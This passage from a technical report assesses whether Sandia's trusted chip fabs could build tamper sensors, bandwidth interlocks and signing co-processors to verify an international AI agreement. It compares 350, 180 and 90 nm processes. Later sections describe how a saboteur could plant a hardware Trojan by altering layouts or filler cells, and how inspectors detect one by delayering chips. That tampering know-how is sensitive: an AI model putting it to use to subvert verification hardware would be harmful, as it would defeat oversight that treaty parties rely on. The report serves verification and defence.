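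Sandia's next process, CMOS8, has 180-nanometre features. Sandia's own descriptions conflict on how close it is to production. Sanchez and Molley listed it as "in development" in 2016. In 2019, NNSA approved plans to install it, and GAO reported that Sandia expected to start using it to make chips for a future weapon at the end of fiscal 2027 (September 2027). According to Sandia's documents, this schedule could not be sped up, and any funding shortfall would delay it.

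CMOS8 has reached technology readiness level five and manufacturing readiness level four, according to Sandia News material from the 2026 edition of the laboratory's annual review, which covers the previous fiscal year. An undated Sandia web page, *Sandia’s Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities*, makes CMOS8 sound finished, because it lists both 350 and 180 nanometres under "CMOS Full Flow Production".

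On the Defense Department's versions of these scales, technology level five of nine means engineers have tested the main components in a realistic environment. Manufacturing level four of ten means they can make the technology in a laboratory, and small-scale production normally starts at level eight. NNSA may define the levels slightly differently, but a process with either score is not ready to supply weapons. "Full flow" probably means that Sandia can take a 180-nanometre wafer through every step in its own fab. A verification programme could probably get prototypes from CMOS8 now, but it should not count on finished devices before late 2027, and then only if the 2020 schedule has held.

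A treaty programme might be willing to use CMOS8 before the weapons programme does, because treaty chips would not have to pass the radiation tests. It would then risk being the first customer to discover the process's flaws. Devices that fail in a rival's data centre would cause arguments over whether the failures were accidental.

Sandia plans to use CMOS8 to make field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Sandia has never put an FPGA in a nuclear weapon, but it hopes that FPGAs will save time, because it could make one common design in advance and program it for different jobs. *A Rad-hard FPGA Tile for Embedded & Platform FPGA Applications* (Teifel 2018) describes the basic unit, a tile that Sandia licensed from Flex Logix and adapted to its radiation-hardened process. Each tile has 2,520 lookup tables, small memories that can each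 implement any logic function of up to six inputs. A block of four tiles has 10,080 lookup tables.

An FPGA would let the parties fix a mistake in a verification device without making new masks, but it would be harder to trust. Teifel's tile loses its configuration when the power goes off, so the device would reload its circuit at every start. Inspectors who had approved the silicon would still need to check which circuit each device had loaded.

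### Three ways to order a chip

An outside customer can order a custom ASIC, share a production run with other customers, or adapt a chip that Sandia has already partly designed and tested. These options differ mainly in how much of the chip the customer controls and how many masks it pays for.

With a custom ASIC, the customer decides what goes on every layer. Sandia supplies a process design kit, a set of models and rules that lets standard design software predict how a circuit will behave in CMOS7. The kit includes ready-made logic cells, memories and analogue blocks. Sandia's engineers can also design the chip for the customer. The customer needs a full set of 24 masks and receives wafers that carry only its own chip. Fixing a design error requires replacing at least some of the masks and sending new wafers through the fab.

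Sandia's multi-project wafers put several customers' designs on one set of masks, so each customer pays only a share of the mask cost but gets fewer copies of its design. The program has been open to outside customers since 2010. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multi-Project Wafer Program* (2019) lists engineering help, packaging and testing as part of the service.

Sharing a run would cause a problem in a treaty programme, because inspectors from a rival state would want to examine masks and wafers that also carry the designs of Sandia's other customers, some of whom work on military systems. The programme could avoid this by filling a whole run itself. A co-processor, a tamper sensor and two or three versions of an interlock would fit on one set of masks, and the parties could test all of them before choosing which to make in larger numbers.

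The quickest route is probably ViArray, Sandia's family of structured ASICs. Sandia designs and tests a standard array of transistors and wiring in advance. The customer's design determines only the pattern of vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers of metal. Each via connects two wires, so changing the pattern turns the same array into a different circuit. If Sandia has partly finished wafers in stock, the customer can skip most of the 26-week process. Sandia advertises a rapid turnaround for ViArray but doesn't say how many weeks it takes.

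Sandia National Laboratories' *Fabrication, Testing and Validation Capabilities* describes two versions. Eiger is purely digital, with 276,000 logic gates and 368 kilobits (46 kilobytes) of working memory. Whistler has half the gates and half the memory, but adds analogue circuits, including 64 comparators, eight analogue-to-digital converters and two temperature sensors. Both measure 12 by 12 millimetres.

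Either version has more than enough logic for an interlock that limits bandwidth, which might need 10,000 to 100,000 gates. Eiger falls just short of 300,000 gates, the low end of the estimate for a co-processor that records and signs, and 46 kilobytes leaves little room for the co-processor's software. Whistler looks like a good match for a tamper sensor because it can already measure voltages and temperatures, but it may use too much power. Sandia disconnects unused transistors from the supply to reduce waste, but its descriptions don't include a standby power figure to compare with the roughly 70 microwatts that a small battery could provide for five years.

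Sandia claims that ViArray's regular, repeating structure also makes a finished part easier to verify, though it publishes no measurements to support this. The claim is plausible because inspectors could study the standard array once, then check each new design by comparing its vias with the agreed pattern. If the parties drew wafers at random from stock that Sandia also used for other work, a saboteur would have to alter the array before knowing which wafers would become treaty devices. But an array contains thousands of spare gates, and a few extra vias could turn some of them into a hardware Trojan, so inspectors would have to look at the whole via layer, including the parts that the design leaves empty.

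For a small first batch, ViArray is the best choice for a slow interlock, and perhaps for a first server-powered tamper sensor. A shared run reserved for the programme would suit the co-processor and a battery-powered sensor, which both need custom circuits. Paying for a full set of masks for each device makes sense only after the parties have tested the designs and want many more copies.

### Packaging, testing and detecting fakes

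Someone could swap or alter a trustworthy chip after it leaves the fab. Sandia reduces this risk by packaging and testing chips at MESA, and the Defense Department's accreditation of its trusted services covers both steps. Sandia can put chips in standard plastic packages with a grid of solder balls or in ceramic carriers, and it can join several chips in one package. SciTechDaily's *Chiplet Technology Becomes Sandia’s Secret Weapon for AI and Quantum* reports that MESA already makes assemblies of chiplets, small chips designed to work together, for the nuclear stockpile and for nonproliferation.

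This skill would help with an interlock that pairs a slow trusted chip with faster commercial hardware. Putting both in one package would shorten the exposed wires between them, which an attacker might tap.

Sandia's engineers run chips hot for hours or days, a test called burn-in, so that weak ones fail before delivery. For the W80-4 warhead, they also built a platform that tests the controller's ASICs and software together at full operating speed. Testing a co-processor this way could show that it signs correct reports when it receives realistic data, but not that it does nothing else, because a hardware Trojan might activate only on a signal that no tester thinks to send.

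When a weapon part fails, Sandia's failure analysis specialists can strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with electron microscopes. They can also scan it with a laser and locate the fault by watching for changes in the power supply's voltage. Treaty inspectors could use much of the same equipment to compare a random sample of devices with the agreed design, though stripping a device destroys it.

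Sandia has focused ion beams, which can cut and reconnect wires inside a finished chip. Engineers use them to test a repair before ordering new masks, but could also use them to alter a device after it passed inspection. The parties would therefore need to watch or seal the devices from the time they leave the fab until they reach the data centre.

Some counterfeit detection methods can check every device without destroying any. Sanchez and Molley mention "Power-Spectral Monitoring" among Sandia's methods. In such tests, engineers apply a changing voltage to a chip's power pins and record how the current responds at different frequencies. A chip with a different internal layout usually gives a different pattern, even if its markings match the genuine chip's. Inspectors could use such a test to check whether an operator had replaced a monitoring device with an imitation.

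The test is much worse at detecting a hidden change made at the fab. A Trojan of a few dozen gates in a chip of several hundred thousand might alter the pattern by less than the normal variation between unaltered chips. The engineers also need a chip they know to be genuine for comparison. If the fab had put the same Trojan in every chip, the reference chip would contain it too, and all the patterns would match. Inspectors would first have to strip and image other chips from the same batch to establish that the reference design was clean.

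## What can be built at 350, 180 and 90 nanometres

Sandia makes its weapon ASICs at 350 nanometres and is preparing a 180-nanometre process. In 2016, Sanchez and Molley also listed 90 nanometres as under consideration, and other fabs already make radiation-hardened chips at that node. A tamper sensor or a slow interlock would fit easily on a chip from any of these processes. An interlock that encrypts a fast data-centre link would not fit on a 350-nanometre chip. It would fit at 180 or 90 nanometres, but the chip could not move data on and off quickly enough.

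### How much fits on an old chip

Engineers measure the size of a digital circuit in gates and the capacity of a process in gates per square millimetre. *Sandia Rad-Hard, Fast-Turn Structured ASIC* (Ma, Teifel and Flores, 2011) gives 8,000 to 10,000 gates per square millimetre for a custom chip in CMOS7, Sandia's 350-nanometre process. Such a chip can run at up to 100 megahertz, or 50 megahertz if it uses on-chip memory, though heavy customisation can raise the speed.

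The number of gates should rise with the square of the reduction in feature size, so it should be about 3.8 times higher at 180 nanometres than at 350, and 15 times higher at 90. Products from the satellite-chip maker Aeroflex offer a rough check. Aeroflex UTMC advertised up to 3 million usable gates at 250 nanometres, and Mobility Engineering's *Radiation-Hardened ASICs* describes a 130-nanometre line with up to 15 million. That is a fivefold increase, compared with the 3.7-fold increase expected from area alone, so the estimates may be slightly low.

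Newer chips are also faster and use less power. Aeroflex's *Mil/Aero ASIC Brochure* gives a maximum toggle rate, the fastest a single storage element can switch, of 375 megahertz at 350 nanometres and 2.4 gigahertz at 180. Whole circuits run several times slower, because signals pass through a chain of gates between clock ticks. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) uses the rule that energy per operation is proportional to the cube of feature size. Aeroflex's 130-nanometre chips use 15 nanowatts per gate per megahertz, so by that rule a 350-nanometre gate should use nearly 20 times as much.

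In this table, "est." marks figures scaled from the published ones.

| | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per square millimetre | 8,000–10,000 | 30,000–38,000 (est.) | 120,000–150,000 (est.) |
| Area of a million gates | 100–125 mm² | 26–33 mm² (est.) | 7–8 mm² (est.) |
| Clock speed | 50–100 MHz | 200–500 MHz (est.) | 500 MHz–1 GHz (est.) |
| Main supply voltage | 3.3 V | 1.8 V | 1.2 V |
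| Power per gate per megahertz | 290 nW (est.) | 40 nW (est.) | 5–10 nW (est.) |

Memory is scarcer than logic on Eiger, Sandia's digital structured ASIC, which holds about 3,100 gates but only 4.1 kilobits of working memory per square millimetre. Teifel, Flores and colleagues describe a much larger related chip in *Six Generations of ViArray Rad-Hard Structured ASICs*. It measures 20 millimetres on each side and has 534,000 gates and about 2 megabits (250 kilobytes) of working memory. It worked, but Sandia dropped it because of its cost and concerns about yield, the share of chips that come out without faults. Eiger, which measures 12 millimetres on each side, went into production. A 350-nanometre verification chip should therefore stay closer to Eiger's 144 square millimetres than to the larger chip's 400.

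### The co-processor

The basic circuits of a co-processor are small. In typical designs, a simple 32-bit processor takes 20,000 to 50,000 gates, a compact AES encryption circuit takes 5,000 to 20,000, and a SHA-256 hashing circuit takes 10,000 to 20,000. Public-key signature arithmetic needs the most, perhaps 50,000 to 250,000 gates depending on speed. At the high end, the four circuits total about 340,000 gates and would occupy roughly 40 square millimetres at 350 nanometres.

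A chip that resists attackers needs much more circuitry. OpenTitan, the open security-chip design, runs two copies of its processor in step to detect faults. It also disguises the power use of its encryption circuits and has 128 kilobytes of working memory. Its logic probably has one to three million gates. At 350 nanometres, that logic would fill 100 to 375 square millimetres without memory, which is too close to the size Sandia abandoned. At 180 nanometres, it would take 26 to 100 square millimetres, and OpenTitan's clock speed of about 100 megahertz would be easy to reach.

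A 350-nanometre co-processor would have to omit some features. It might have 300,000 to 400,000 gates and 32 to 64 kilobytes of on-chip memory, with the rest of its software stored on an ordinary memory chip. It would check each piece of software against a stored hash before running it.

Such a chip would be slow but usable. A SHA-256 circuit needs 64 clock cycles to process 64 bytes, so at 100 megahertz it hashes 100 megabytes a second. Eighty copies would fit in about 130 square millimetres and cut the time to hash an H100's memory from 13 minutes to ten seconds, but the chip would then have to take in eight gigabytes a second.

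Signing would probably take a few milliseconds. Wahby and colleagues found that a 350-nanometre circuit needs 26 nanoseconds to multiply two 61-bit numbers in the modular arithmetic that cryptography uses. A common type of signature involves roughly 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each of which breaks down into about 50 of these smaller ones, so a single multiplier would take about five milliseconds. In a test of the device's location, that would add about 750 kilometres of uncertainty, although designers could avoid most of the delay by doing most of the calculation before the challenge arrives.

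The co-processor also has to connect to a modern server. Eiger's pins are compatible with PCI, a 1990s standard for expansion cards that carries about 133 megabytes a second. Servers now use PCI Express. Even its original version sends 2.5 gigabits a second over each lane, which is too fast for a 350-nanometre chip. A better choice would be the slow management bus that servers already use to read temperatures and control fans. It could carry ten kilobytes of logs a second, but not full snapshots of an accelerator's memory.

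A chip that recomputes the accelerator's results would need to perform about ten trillion operations a second to match a 192nd of an H100. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a total takes about 500 gates. A 144-square-millimetre chip filled with these circuits would hold about 2,600 at 350 nanometres and perform half a trillion operations a second. A chip of the same size might perform six trillion at 180 nanometres and more than 40 trillion at 90. Real chips also need room for memory and wiring, and many AI calculations use numbers with more than 8 bits, so the full design looks sensible only at 90 nanometres. Chips made at 350 or 180 nanometres could still recompute a much smaller sample.

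### Encrypting a 400-gigabit link

AES puts each 128-bit block through 10 to 14 rounds of scrambling. A fast core has separate hardware for every round, so a new block can enter on each clock tick while earlier blocks move through the later rounds. At 100 megahertz, such a core processes 12.8 gigabits a second, so a 400-gigabit link needs 32 cores in each direction.

Each core would need roughly 300,000 gates, including the circuit that detects changes to a message. At 350 nanometres, 32 cores would occupy about 1,000 to 1,200 square millimetres, at least two and a half times the area of Sandia's abandoned chip. They would use about 280 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100. Memory would be another bottleneck, because at 50 megahertz the buffers holding incoming messages would have to supply 8,000 bits every clock cycle.

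At 180 nanometres, a single AES processor could reach 30 to 70 gigabits per second (Hodjat and Verbauwhede, 2006, *Area-throughput trade-offs for fully pipelined 30 to 70 Gbits/s AES processors*). Six to 14 such cores could encrypt one direction of the link, using roughly 50 to 140 square millimetres and 40 watts. Sandia's hardening might slow them down, but Teifel reports that the logic in Sandia's 180-nanometre FPGA tile is about as fast as in a commercial FPGA of the same generation. At 90 nanometres, four to seven cores would fit in less than 20 square millimetres and use 5 to 10 watts.

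An interlock that authenticated a random sample of one message in 50 would have to process only eight gigabits a second, which a single 350-nanometre core could manage. However, all 400 gigabits would still have to pass through the device each second.

### Getting data on and off the chip

A 400-gigabit port usually sends data over four lanes of 100 gigabits a second or eight lanes of 50. At the edge of the chip, a circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) converts between each fast lane and many slower wires inside. It must also recover the signal's timing and correct distortion from transmission. On a 100-gigabit lane, each pulse carries two bits and lasts about 20 trillionths of a second.

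CMOS7 is far too slow for the link. Judging by Aeroflex's toggle rate, a simple 350-nanometre output circuit could send a few hundred megabits a second. Eiger has 239 ordinary data pins and eight faster pairs of pins, each of which sends a signal as the difference between two wires. If every ordinary pin ran at 100 megabits a second and every pair at 500, the chip would move 28 gigabits a second in total, or 7% of what the link needs in one direction.

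Commercial SerDes circuits typically ran at two or three gigabits a second per lane at 180 nanometres and at six to ten at 90. Engineers have built faster research prototypes at both nodes, but none that approach 100 gigabits a second on an ordinary lane. A 90-nanometre interlock would need at least 40 lanes in each direction, compared with the network card's four. To plug into the port, it would need a separate converter chip made at a newer node, and the parties would have to decide whether to trust that chip.

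*Sandia National Laboratories Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick, 2020) lists optical devices that can vary a beam of light more than 50 billion times a second, about what a 100-gigabit lane requires. An electronic circuit would still have to put the bits in order and drive the device at that speed. Sandia's MicroFab makes fast transistors that might do this, but mostly in very small circuits, so building a complete SerDes there would be a research project.

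None of this affects an interlock that limits bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that bandwidth limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Chips of the 350-nanometre generation routinely handled Ethernet at 10 and 100 megabits a second, and the proposed limit is one megabit a second. The interlock's logic would take up 1 to 13 square millimetres. When an operator needed to load a new model, the chip could open a separate switch on a fast link and record how long it stayed open, without handling the data. Inspectors would have to check that nothing else could open the switch.

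### Why tamper sensors suit an old node

A tamper sensor does little computing but has to run on a battery for years. Sandia National Laboratories says it uses 350-nanometre features to get lower leakage, higher supply voltages, better matching between transistors and a broader signal range. These claims come from a fact sheet promoting the process, but they agree with basic chip physics, and all four would help a battery-powered monitor.

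**Leakage** is the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off. It rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt reduction in the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Designers had to lower thresholds as supply voltages fell from 3.3 volts at 350 nanometres to 1.8 at 180 and about 1.2 at 90. The insulation beneath each transistor's gate also became thinner, and at 90 nanometres it is often only about two nanometres thick, which is thin enough for electrons to start passing through.

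The sensor's battery budget is about 23 microamps. If all 138,000 gates of Whistler, Sandia's partly analogue structured ASIC, stayed connected to the supply, leakage of 0.17 nanoamps per gate would use up that budget. A tamper sensor might need only 5,000 gates, which would raise the allowance to 4.6 nanoamps each. Whistler could come close to that allowance because its designers can disconnect unused transistors. Ma and colleagues add that parts of such a chip can sleep while others work.

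Older transistors use more energy each time they switch, but that matters little at a low clock speed. At 32 kilohertz, 5,000 gates would use about 48 microwatts if every gate switched on every tick, and about 5 microwatts if a tenth of them did. An analogue measuring circuit that draws one milliamp for ten microseconds, a thousand times a second, averages 10 microamps, or 30 microwatts at three volts. If a tenth of the gates switch on each tick, these rough figures leave about half of the 70-microwatt budget for leakage, the clock and the key memory.

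With the higher supply voltage, a three-volt battery could power the chip directly. A 1.2-volt chip would need a regulator, which itself uses some current. But three volts is slightly below CMOS7's normal supply, and the battery's voltage would fall with age, so Sandia would have to show that the sensor still worked at perhaps 2.5 volts. The higher supply voltage also widens the signal range, which makes small changes in the enclosure's conductor easier to distinguish from noise.

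**Matching** between transistors affects how often an alarm goes off falsely. A comparator detects which of two voltages is higher, using a pair of transistors that should be identical but never quite are. If the mismatch shifts the comparator's threshold by five millivolts, the alarm will go off five millivolts too early or too late. Better matching lets designers make the alarm more sensitive without causing more false alarms, which is especially valuable if an alarm destroys the accelerator.

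Whistler has comparators, temperature sensors, six voltage references, five current monitors and a recorder for brief analogue signals, according to Teifel and colleagues. The recorder might help detect an attacker disturbing the power supply. Sandia National Laboratories also has engineers who design extremely low-power sensor systems and anti-tamper methods.

A newer process could also make a good sensor. The 90-nanometre process at SkyWater, a foundry in Minnesota, offers 3.3-volt transistors alongside its faster ones, and designers could make those 3.3-volt transistors large. But at 350 nanometres the ordinary transistors already have the right properties, and the slower speed doesn't hurt the sensor's performance.

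### Joining a trusted chip to faster ones

Sandia has faced the same conflict between trust and speed in its own work, and responded with a project called Secure, Efficient, Extreme Environment Computing (SEEEC). According to McCormick, the project had $9 million over three years and about 30 staff from four of the laboratory's divisions. The plan was to put several chiplets in one package. A "trusted master processor", made in Sandia's 180-nanometre process, would sit beside commercial memory, a radar processor and machine-learning accelerators. Gold contacts, pressed together with heat, would connect the chiplets.

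*Low Volume, High Mix R&D and High Reliability Production at Sandia* (List, 2022) describes SEEEC as joining a supervisor core to a state-of-the-art commercial processor. Neither presentation gives test results, so they show that Sandia has worked on the design, but not that it is secure. Sandia's partners also use foreign fabs for fast circuits. *Powering up computing capacity* (ASU News, 2022) describes a later project in which Sandia and several universities set out to add experimental analogue memory to chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

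Another US government project is closer to what a data centre would need. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a secure, low-power processor chiplet to accompany commercial electronics that are "powerful but vulnerable". The department is starting with aerospace and defence but expects the chiplet to be useful in data servers later.

Putting the chips in one package would also make it easier to move data between them, because the connections are so short that thousands of slow wires can replace a few fast lanes. At 100 megahertz, 4,000 wires would carry 400 gigabits a second. Sandia designed a stackable version of Eiger with 42,000 connections through its front and back faces, though some carry power. List reports that more than 99.99% of connections work in Sandia's bonded infrared imagers. At that rate, a 4,000-wire link would average fewer than 0.4 broken wires, and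 engineers could add spares.

In a fast interlock built this way, the commercial chip would handle the network lanes and the encryption, and the trusted chip would manage the keys and sign the logs. This could work even at 350 nanometres, since the trusted chip would not process most of the data.

### What the trusted chip can guarantee

The trusted chip can protect its key so that nobody else can sign reports with it. It can also keep the commercial chip switched off until it has checked that chip's software against an approved hash, and cut the power if something goes wrong. However, the hash covers only software, so it cannot reveal a hardware Trojan in the commercial chip's circuits.

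The trusted chip could instead check the commercial chip's results. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby and colleagues describe a way to do this without repeating the whole calculation. The fast, untrusted chip is the prover, and the slow, trusted one is the verifier. The calculation is divided into layers of additions and multiplications. The prover sends its answer, and the verifier replies with random numbers that turn the claim that the answer is right into a claim about the layer below. They repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier already has and can use to check the last claim. A wrong answer gets through only if the random numbers happen to hide the error.

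Suppose the calculation has *d* layers of *G* operations, the answer has *G* values, and the arithmetic uses numbers up to a large prime *p*. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is then below (log₂*G* + 5*d* log₂*G*)/*p*. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, this is about 6 in 10¹⁶. The limit holds however much computing power the prover has.

The savings are much less impressive. If half of those operations were multiplications, doing the whole calculation on the trusted chip would take about 164,000 multiplications, while the verifier would need about 100,000 by the paper's formula. The savings grow with the number of layers, because each extra layer adds 8,192 multiplications to the direct method but only 98 to the verifier's work.

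Wahby and colleagues modelled a 350-nanometre verifier with a 7-nanometre prover, which is close to what Sandia could attempt. Counting both chips, their system was two to three times better than a trusted chip working alone on large versions of one mathematical transform, and about twice as good on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve operations. These results come from simulations and circuit models, not finished chips. The method helps only if the prover's technology is more than a decade ahead of the verifier's and the calculation has tens of thousands of operations. It also needs far more computing resources than running the calculation unchecked.

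The method handles matrix multiplication well, but the rounding and comparisons that AI models also use take many additions and multiplications to express. The verifier also needs a supply of secret data prepared in advance. At 10,000 checks a second, a 10-terabyte drive of this data would last about a day, so someone whom both governments trusted would have to keep delivering new drives. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes a later system that accounts for the resources used in this preparation, which earlier calculations for verifiable ASICs had left out.

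Encryption is easier to check. If the trusted chip sets the session key and the number that makes each encryption unique, each message has only one correct encrypted version. The commercial chip could send a hash of every encrypted message, and the trusted chip could then re-encrypt a random sample and compare the hashes. A 400-gigabit link carries about 12 million four-kilobyte messages a second. Checking one in 1,000 would mean re-encrypting 0.4 gigabits a second, which a single 350-nanometre core could easily handle. This would catch a Trojan that corrupted one message in a million after about 80 seconds on average.

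This check has two weaknesses. The commercial chip controls the network connection, so it could send one message and give the trusted chip the hash of another. A trusted chip at the receiving end could compare hashes, but that would fail if both commercial chips contained the same Trojan. The commercial chip also knows the session key and could leak it through tiny delays in its traffic. A leak of one bit a second would reveal a 256-bit key in less than five minutes. Changing keys more often would help, but a faster leak could still reveal each key before it changed.

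The chips also have to be isolated from each other. Wahby and colleagues assume that the prover can affect the verifier only through the agreed connection, cannot see the verifier's secrets, and cannot communicate with anything else. They suggest that this might require separate power supplies and shielding. A shared package makes isolation harder, because the commercial chip could pick up small changes in the trusted chip's power use and work out the key. Designers can reduce this leakage, and *AES-Based Security Coprocessor IC in 0.18-μm CMOS* (Hwang, Tiri and colleagues, 2006) describes a 180-nanometre chip that resists this kind of attack.

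Two commercial chips from different makers could check each other. Wahby and colleagues point out that this gives no protection if the foundries collude, and few foundries can make advanced chips. Collusion seems less likely between an American supplier and a Chinese one working under a treaty. Both chips could encrypt each message in turn, so that a leak of one key would not expose the contents. Every interlock would need a second fast chip.

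Ma and colleagues argue that a structured ASIC could be somewhat trustworthy even if an outside fab made the underlying array, as long as a trusted fab added the layers that define the circuit. The outside fab would not know which gates the final design would use, though a saboteur could still target the clock or reset circuits, which almost every design uses. This approach could give a government fab access to denser arrays, but its equipment would have to match the outside fab's finer wiring.

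### Verdict for each device

In the table, "paired" means that a trusted chip works alongside a commercial one. Pairing makes a fast interlock possible at every node, but with the weaknesses described above.

| Device | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper sensor | Yes, the best match | Yes, preferably with higher-voltage transistors | Yes, but leakage needs care |
| Interlock that limits bandwidth | Yes | Yes, but no need for it | Yes, but no need for it |
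| Co-processor that records and signs | A reduced version with outside memory | Yes, probably including OpenTitan's main defences | Yes, with room to spare |
| Co-processor that also recomputes results | Only a very small sample | Part of the workload | Yes, if it can get the data fast enough |
| Interlock that encrypts at 400 Gb/s | Paired only | Enough logic, but paired for the link | Enough logic, but paired for the link |

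## Whether a rival state could trust chips from a weapons laboratory

Sandia could probably make a good tamper sensor and a slow interlock, but a rival state such as China would also have to allow these American-made devices into its own data centres, or trust their readings from data centres in the United States. Sandia's fab holds a Defense Department accreditation in the category with the strictest protection requirements, but the scheme exists to reassure American buyers.

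### What accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, runs a programme that accredits trusted chip suppliers. GAO traces the programme to 2004, when the Defense Department contracted IBM to give the whole government access to leading-edge chips from a secure plant. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. DMEA accredits each service separately, including design, mask making, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing.

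Suppliers need security clearances for their premises and staff, and a documented chain of custody showing who held the designs and wafers at each step. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a presentation promoting the programme, also lists audits, process controls and quality systems. Sandia already had accreditation for chip design when its fab won Category 1A status, which covers classified and unclassified chips. *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation* (Sandia National Laboratories) names only the 350-nanometre process, so the 180-nanometre process may need separate approval.

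The rules for trusted suppliers let an American buyer conclude that no foreign intelligence service is likely to have had unsupervised access to a chip. The same rules would hinder a treaty inspector. They require the supplier to protect its chips from unauthorised reverse engineering and from unauthorised attempts to find their functions or weaknesses, and most of an inspector's job is work of this kind. The US government could authorise the inspections, but it would be asking the fab to help foreigners study its chips in ways its accreditation is meant to prevent.

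Accrediting a fab does not prove, even to Americans, that its chips are free of tampering. Congress asked the Air Force's chief scientist to review the Pentagon's methods, and *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the conclusions of a panel of 27 experts. The panel found that the trusted-foundry approach rests on "trusting humans" and mainly protects secrets. The approach assumes that a fab's normal practices prevent tampering, but does not verify this. The panel thought it was reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff had not subverted production. A Chinese official has no reason to make that assumption about people the US government chose.

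In May 2020, a senior Pentagon research director told an industry forum that the trusted-foundry model had failed and that the department would adopt "zero trust", which means validating everything it buys, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). A more senior official replied in 2022 that the department could not plan a full transition until the new method had been shown to work. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) still requires the department to buy custom military chips from accredited suppliers.

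The new method looks for anomalies in a fab's own production data. A batch of wafers that waited unusually long between steps, or that a machine processed differently from neighbouring batches, might have been tampered with. Treaty parties could adapt this method, and Sandia could give inspectors the records for treaty wafers. But Coleman's panel expected such data to add little at older plants without automation, and a fab's operators could falsify its records to cheat.

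### The most capable suspect

Engineers working on nuclear disarmament have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the object's radiation would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is an instrument that measures the radiation and shows only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that the host must be sure the instrument leaks nothing, while the inspector must be sure it contains no hidden switch that lets the host choose the result. Glaser says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

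In an American data centre, the United States would be the host. A Sandia co-processor there would be the machine that Glaser describes, and China could not rely on its reports. In a Chinese data centre, the United States would be the inspector, and a Sandia device would suit it because American officials would trust the device's key. China would then worry about leaks and kill switches. But it would have physical control of the device, so it could read everything the device sent, put it in a metal cage to block radio signals, and take a few devices apart. These precautions work better against leaks than against a kill switch, which could run on an internal counter without an outside signal.

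American officials could make a reasonable case for Sandia. Its security would keep out third parties, such as a government that wanted the agreement to fail. The United States would also depend on the devices, so it would have a reason not to plant a weakness for its own spies that Chinese engineers might use to forge reports. If inspectors found a Trojan, Washington could lose the agreement and much of its credibility. Sandia also has relevant experience, having developed the Trusted Radiation Inspection System, a prominent information barrier.

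Most of these arguments are about motive, but a suspicious government would care more about what Sandia can do. Sandia can design, make, package and test a chip on a closed site, and it has ion beams that can rewire a finished circuit. Employees with clearances could not freely tell the public what they saw. A Trojan might be worthwhile even if it were used only once, in a crisis, when losing the treaty would matter less. Kütt and Glaser found that in thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both host and inspector. That includes Sandia's instrument and the equipment that American researchers built for a joint initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would be right to refuse Sandia's chips unless its own experts could examine them.

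### How a hardware Trojan gets into a chip

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare event, such as a particular number arriving at an input, and activates the payload, which might leak a key or switch off the chip. A Trojan in a co-processor might instead make the chip's secret keys predictable, so that whoever planted it could forge reports without touching the device again.

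A saboteur on the design team can hide the extra circuit in the code that describes the chip, or in a borrowed ready-made block. Someone at the mask shop or fab can alter the layout instead. A layout consists of cells, small groups of transistors that each perform a simple function. Designers fill the gaps between them with cells that do nothing. The saboteur can replace some of this filler with working cells, connect them to the circuit and make new masks. The saboteur can also swap one working cell for a different type, which needs no spare room.

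Coleman's panel rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, testing and final programming, but medium to low in mask making and wafer fabrication. The panel was considering an outside adversary attacking American military chips, and thought altering the process at a modern plant without detection would be extremely difficult. These ratings don't apply to a treaty, because the suspect would own the fab and could tell its staff not to report tampering. Sandia can also carry out every stage on one site, which limits how many outsiders handle a chip but gives a Chinese inspector fewer independent people to rely on.

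### Looking for a Trojan under a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) reports a public test of how well inspectors can find a Trojan by stripping a chip and photographing it. The test used four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with a total of 3.4 million cells. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design files, adding cells in some places and replacing them in others. It did not manufacture altered chips, so a "blue team" had to find where the genuine chips differed from the altered files.

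The blue team worked from the back of each chip, because the cells lie in the bottom layer, beneath the wiring. It milled away most of the silicon and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide. It then photographed the exposed surface in tiles with an electron microscope. Software joined the tiles into one image, matched the image to the design file, and cut out a picture of every cell. The software checked for added cells by looking for vias, which working cells have and filler cells lack. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type specified in the design.

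| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

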